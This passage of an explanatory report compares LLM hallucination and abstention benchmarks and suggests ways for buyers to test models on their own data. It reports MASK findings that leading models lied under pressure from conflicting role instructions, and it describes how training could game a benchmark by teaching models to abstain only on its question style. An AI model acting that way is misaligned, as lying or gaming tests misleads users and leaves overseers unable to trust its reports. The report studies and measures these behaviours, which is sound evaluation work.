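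The figures of 0.97 to 0.99 are inflated because the unanswerable questions in SelfAware use different vocabulary from the answerable ones. A classifier given only the words of the question scored 0.87. SQuAD 2.0 has similar cues. Wagner therefore repeated the test on 1,000 real questions from Reddit, half of which had a false premise. On these, the word-only classifier scored 0.59, confidence scored 0.50 to 0.58, and internal activity scored 0.69 to 0.78. Internal activity still did better than confidence, but by a smaller margin.

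Models instructed to look for false premises also disputed many sound ones. Llama 3.1 8B disputed 74% of the false premises and 57% of the sound ones, while Qwen2.5 7B disputed 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound ones. When a probe selected which questions received the instruction, Llama disputed 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound ones.

A closed-book score is therefore a weak basis for choosing a model for document work. Every AA-Omniscience question has an answer, so a model can do well by withholding answers in which it has little confidence. In document work, it also has to detect when the document doesn't contain the answer. If a contract states no notice period, a model asked for one may be quite confident of "30 days" because that period is so common in contracts.

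GPT-4o declined only 1% of the questions in SimpleQA, but in Li and colleagues' test it replied "Not Provided" to about 86% of the questions whose passages lacked the answer. Part of the difference must come from the instructions, since Li and colleagues told the model to use only the passage.

Wagner's evidence is indirect, because his models were small and neither of these question sets came with passages. He cites Lavi and colleagues, who found an internal signal for unanswerable questions in passage-based datasets and could also use it on SelfAware and the Reddit questions. Models may therefore detect gaps in a document and faults in a question in partly similar ways. Itai and colleagues found that the internal directions controlling abstention for unclear questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests only partly overlap, but they tested just two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters.

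A buyer can measure the relevant behaviour directly by writing 200 questions about their own documents and asking each one twice, once with the passage that answers it and once with the answer removed. The difference between the two abstention rates shows whether the model abstains more when the answer is missing. With 200 questions, each rate has a margin of error of at most about ±7 points. AbstentionBench's overall results are not a good substitute, partly because its two-label scoring counts "I don't know" as a mistake when a question is answerable but too hard for the model.

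### From short questions to long replies

A model can avoid an error in a short-answer test by declining the question, but in a long reply it has to recognise any doubtful detail and leave it out. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested long replies with 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the first two replies, another language model read the reply and wrote a follow-up question, so each conversation had three turns. The instructions required citations for factual claims.

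In law, research and medicine, a program extracted individual claims from the replies and searched for the cited sources. It opened full documents, including PDFs, because search excerpts often omit the relevant passage. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source didn't exist as cited or didn't support what the model attributed to it. In programming, where citations are rare, the grader checked whole replies for invented packages, functions and installation commands.

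To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three cited subjects and checked up to five claims per reply. These are the hallucination rates for the two models that they tested both with and without web search:

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
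| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search prevented most invented references. On the research questions, it reduced GPT-5.2's faulty references from 28.1% of claims to 6.4%, but the source still did not support 51.6% of the claims, down from 73.8%, partly because the models could not open PDFs from their search results, while the grader could. On short questions, search leaves few errors. GPT-5's thinking version scored 95.1% on SimpleQA with search, close to the limit set by errors in the benchmark's labels.

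A claim counts as a hallucination if the cited paper doesn't contain it or supports it only in part, even if the claim is true, so a rate of 84% doesn't mean that 84% of the claims were false. The grader agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about content, and the two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%, but this check covered only about 120 claims from ten replies. The program also skips expressions of doubt when it extracts claims, so the result is closest to an error rate among attempted answers.

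HalluHard and the first version of AA-Omniscience have several models in common, and the AA hallucination rate would have been a bad predictor for these three:

| Model | AA-Omniscience accuracy | AA hallucination rate | HalluHard rate without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 39% | 81% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 88% | 61.9% |

Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of the three models on AA-Omniscience, 26%, but the highest on HalluHard, so its AA score would have been a poor reason to choose it for research summaries. The models' order on HalluHard instead follows their accuracy, perhaps because Haiku could decline a short question it didn't know but had to write something in a long reply. Three models are too few to establish a rule, and the settings differed, with GPT-5 running at high reasoning effort on AA-Omniscience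 and at medium on HalluHard.

Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions to find out when models abstain. For art and research papers, they used the same question templates for obscure real works and invented ones. One question asks for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by Abir Karmakar, and another asks which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", which doesn't exist. Models tended to decline questions about invented works and guess when asked about obscure ones. The researchers suspect that an obscure work leaves some trace in the training data, enough for a model to attempt an answer but not to get it right.

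This comparison uses 200 of the questions, since the sets on history, geography and science mixed obscure and invented subjects. Wagner's results support the same conclusion. Gemma 2 2B was the smallest model in his study. Its confidence separated questions about invented countries from questions about real ones with a score of 0.90, but was nearly useless on SelfAware.

Jung and Gonen's finding that abstention on invented concepts correlates with abstention on rare ones is consistent with this, because two rates can correlate and still differ greatly. If three models decline 90%, 80% and 70% of questions about invented things and 50%, 40% and 30% of those about rare ones, the correlation is perfect even though each model's rate is 40 percentage points lower for rare things. A developer who wants to know how a model handles obscure facts should therefore test it on obscure facts with known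 answers.

For long replies, a company could collect real requests from its staff, including follow-ups, and check the claims in the replies against their sources. Follow-ups matter because about 4% to 20% of the faulty references in first replies to research questions reappeared later in the conversation, depending on the model.

The company should count wrong claims per reply as well as the share of claims that are wrong. A reply with 20 claims, 10% of them wrong, contains two errors, while a reply with five claims, 20% of them wrong, contains one. HalluHard can't show this difference because it samples at most five claims from each reply.

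### Training on the test

A score also stops predicting behaviour outside the test if training has prepared the model for that particular test. In the simplest case, the model has memorised the answers. To detect this, Artificial Analysis compares scores on the public and private AA-Omniscience questions. When version 1.1 launched, the two sets of scores were almost the same across 86 models, with a correlation of 0.991.

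The result rules out a general advantage on the public questions at that date. It also shows that the public sample is about as hard as the rest, which makes it a good baseline for later checks. But models had had little chance to train on the public sample because it was new, so testing models released after it will be more informative. Averages can also hide an exception. If one model had gained 15 points by memorising the public questions, the average difference across 86 models would have moved by less than 0.2 points. Checking a particular model therefore requires comparing its own two scores.

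Even if a model scores equally on the public and private questions, it may have learned to abstain only on questions of this style. Each question in both sets asks for an expert fact and has one short answer in a stated format, and the prompt permits the model to say it doesn't know. A developer could generate thousands of similar questions without copying any from the benchmark, and train a model to decline the ones it usually gets wrong. The model would then improve equally on both sets, but users who ask questions in other forms would benefit only if it also became more careful with those.

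The format of a question affects whether models abstain. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding an "Unknown" option to true-or-false questions sharply increased abstention in every model tested. Without the option, the models correctly answered most of the questions they declined with it. Guessing would get half of these right, so this finding alone doesn't prove that the models knew the answers.

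Training can have a similarly narrow effect. Li and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model to abstain. It kept its accuracy on answerable questions in their main test but lost accuracy on unfamiliar news questions.

A developer could detect such a habit by asking for the same facts in different forms. The developer could start with 200 facts that a model declines to give about 60% of the time when the question looks like one from AA-Omniscience. The next step would be to ask for a letter to a customer, a table or a short briefing that requires each fact, without mentioning that the model may decline. If the model now supplies a value nearly every time, its benchmark score is a poor guide to how it will write letters. The test should include easy facts too, or a model could pass by becoming reluctant to write anything specific.

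### Ignorance and dishonesty

A wrong answer in a benchmark doesn't show whether the model could have given the right one. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separate accuracy (whether a model's beliefs match the facts) from honesty (whether its statements match its beliefs). They argue that many supposed tests of honesty measure accuracy instead.

Scale Labs' *MASK* defines a model's "belief" by whether its answers are consistent. Testers ask the model a direct question three times in a neutral setting. If the answers agree, they ask two related questions, and if those answers are also consistent, they treat the shared answer as the model's belief. Otherwise they record that it has none. In a separate prompt, they pressure the model to say something else, for example by giving it a role whose aims conflict with the truth, and a grader compares its statement with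 the belief.

For example, the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. With invented replies, the possible results look like this:

| Belief in a neutral setting | Statement under pressure | Accuracy of the statement | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 11.4% | Correct | Honest |
| 15% | 15% | Wrong | Honest |
| 11.4% | 5% | Wrong | Dishonest |
| 15% | 11.4% | Correct | Dishonest |
| Answers vary | 5% | Wrong | No belief to compare |

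AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA would count the second, third and fifth rows as the same kind of error. Their prompts don't push a model towards a false answer, so most of their wrong answers probably resemble the second and fifth rows. A model's hallucination rate is therefore not evidence of whether it lies, or of whether it will be honest when its instructions favour a false answer.

Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and that leading models often lied under pressure. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are out of date. Contributors wrote the prompts to get seven particular models to lie, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rate of lying is higher than it would be in ordinary use.

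A company that uses a model in a sales role could run the same comparison on its own products. It would ask the model several times, in neutral terms, whether a policy covers flood damage, and then ask again under the sales assistant's instructions. The company should measure the share of facts with a stable neutral answer that the assistant contradicts. It should also count how often the assistant claims not to know something that the model reliably states in the neutral setting. A check for contradictions would miss these cases because "I don't know" makes no claim about flood cover, and an ordinary abstention benchmark would count them as caution.

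### The same question on different days

Benchmark developers usually test a fixed version of a model once. The public uses chatbots that companies update, many of which search the web, so the same question may get a different answer the next day. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. Its staff assessed the replies for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, use of current information, consistency, and balance on civic questions.

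Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods on the more sensitive subjects. The failures often concerned facts that had changed or that differ between the four nations of the United Kingdom. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the results, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok and describes several cases. On some days, several chatbots correctly said that England last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but on other days they said 2022. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

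Another error came from arithmetic on correct figures. On 4 August, Gemini reported 12,210 arrivals by small boat in the first half of 2026. It had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, so the result wrongly included arrivals on 1 August. A closed-book test of recall would not reveal this kind of mistake.

Asking five chatbots 22 questions a day for 70 days yields up to 7,700 replies, but 22 questions are too few to give an overall error rate for chatbots. The test also can't separate the possible causes of a change in the replies, such as chance, different search results or an update to the product.

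A model's answer to the same question can change by chance. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT ten times, with identical prompts, whether each of more than 700 research claims was true. ChatGPT was right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but for several claims it answered "true" five times and "false" five times.

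A benchmark score can stay stable while many individual answers change between right and wrong. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering correctly on 600 of 3,000 questions and always gets the same result on the others. Its accuracy will typically vary by only about 0.4 points between runs, because gains and losses nearly cancel out. Yet around 300 questions, a tenth of the total, will change between right and wrong from one run to the next. The stability of AA-Omniscience scores over ten runs is therefore good evidence about the model's average accuracy, but it doesn't reliably show whether a user will get the same answer twice.

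The average score is also a poor guide to the worst replies. The Open Data Institute tested models on questions about British public services and found that the quality of replies varied greatly in every model, with a long tail of poor ones. It also found that models became less accurate when the prompt included examples to follow.

The operator of a public service could choose perhaps 100 questions that its users ask, repeat each ten times within an hour, and then ask each one daily for several weeks. The repeats within an hour show how much the answers vary by chance, and any additional variation across days suggests that the product, its search results or the facts have changed. The operator should report the share of questions answered correctly every time, alongside average accuracy and abstention. They also need to update the reference answers as rules change, because otherwise a chatbot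 that gives last year's rate of asylum support every day would be marked correct every time.
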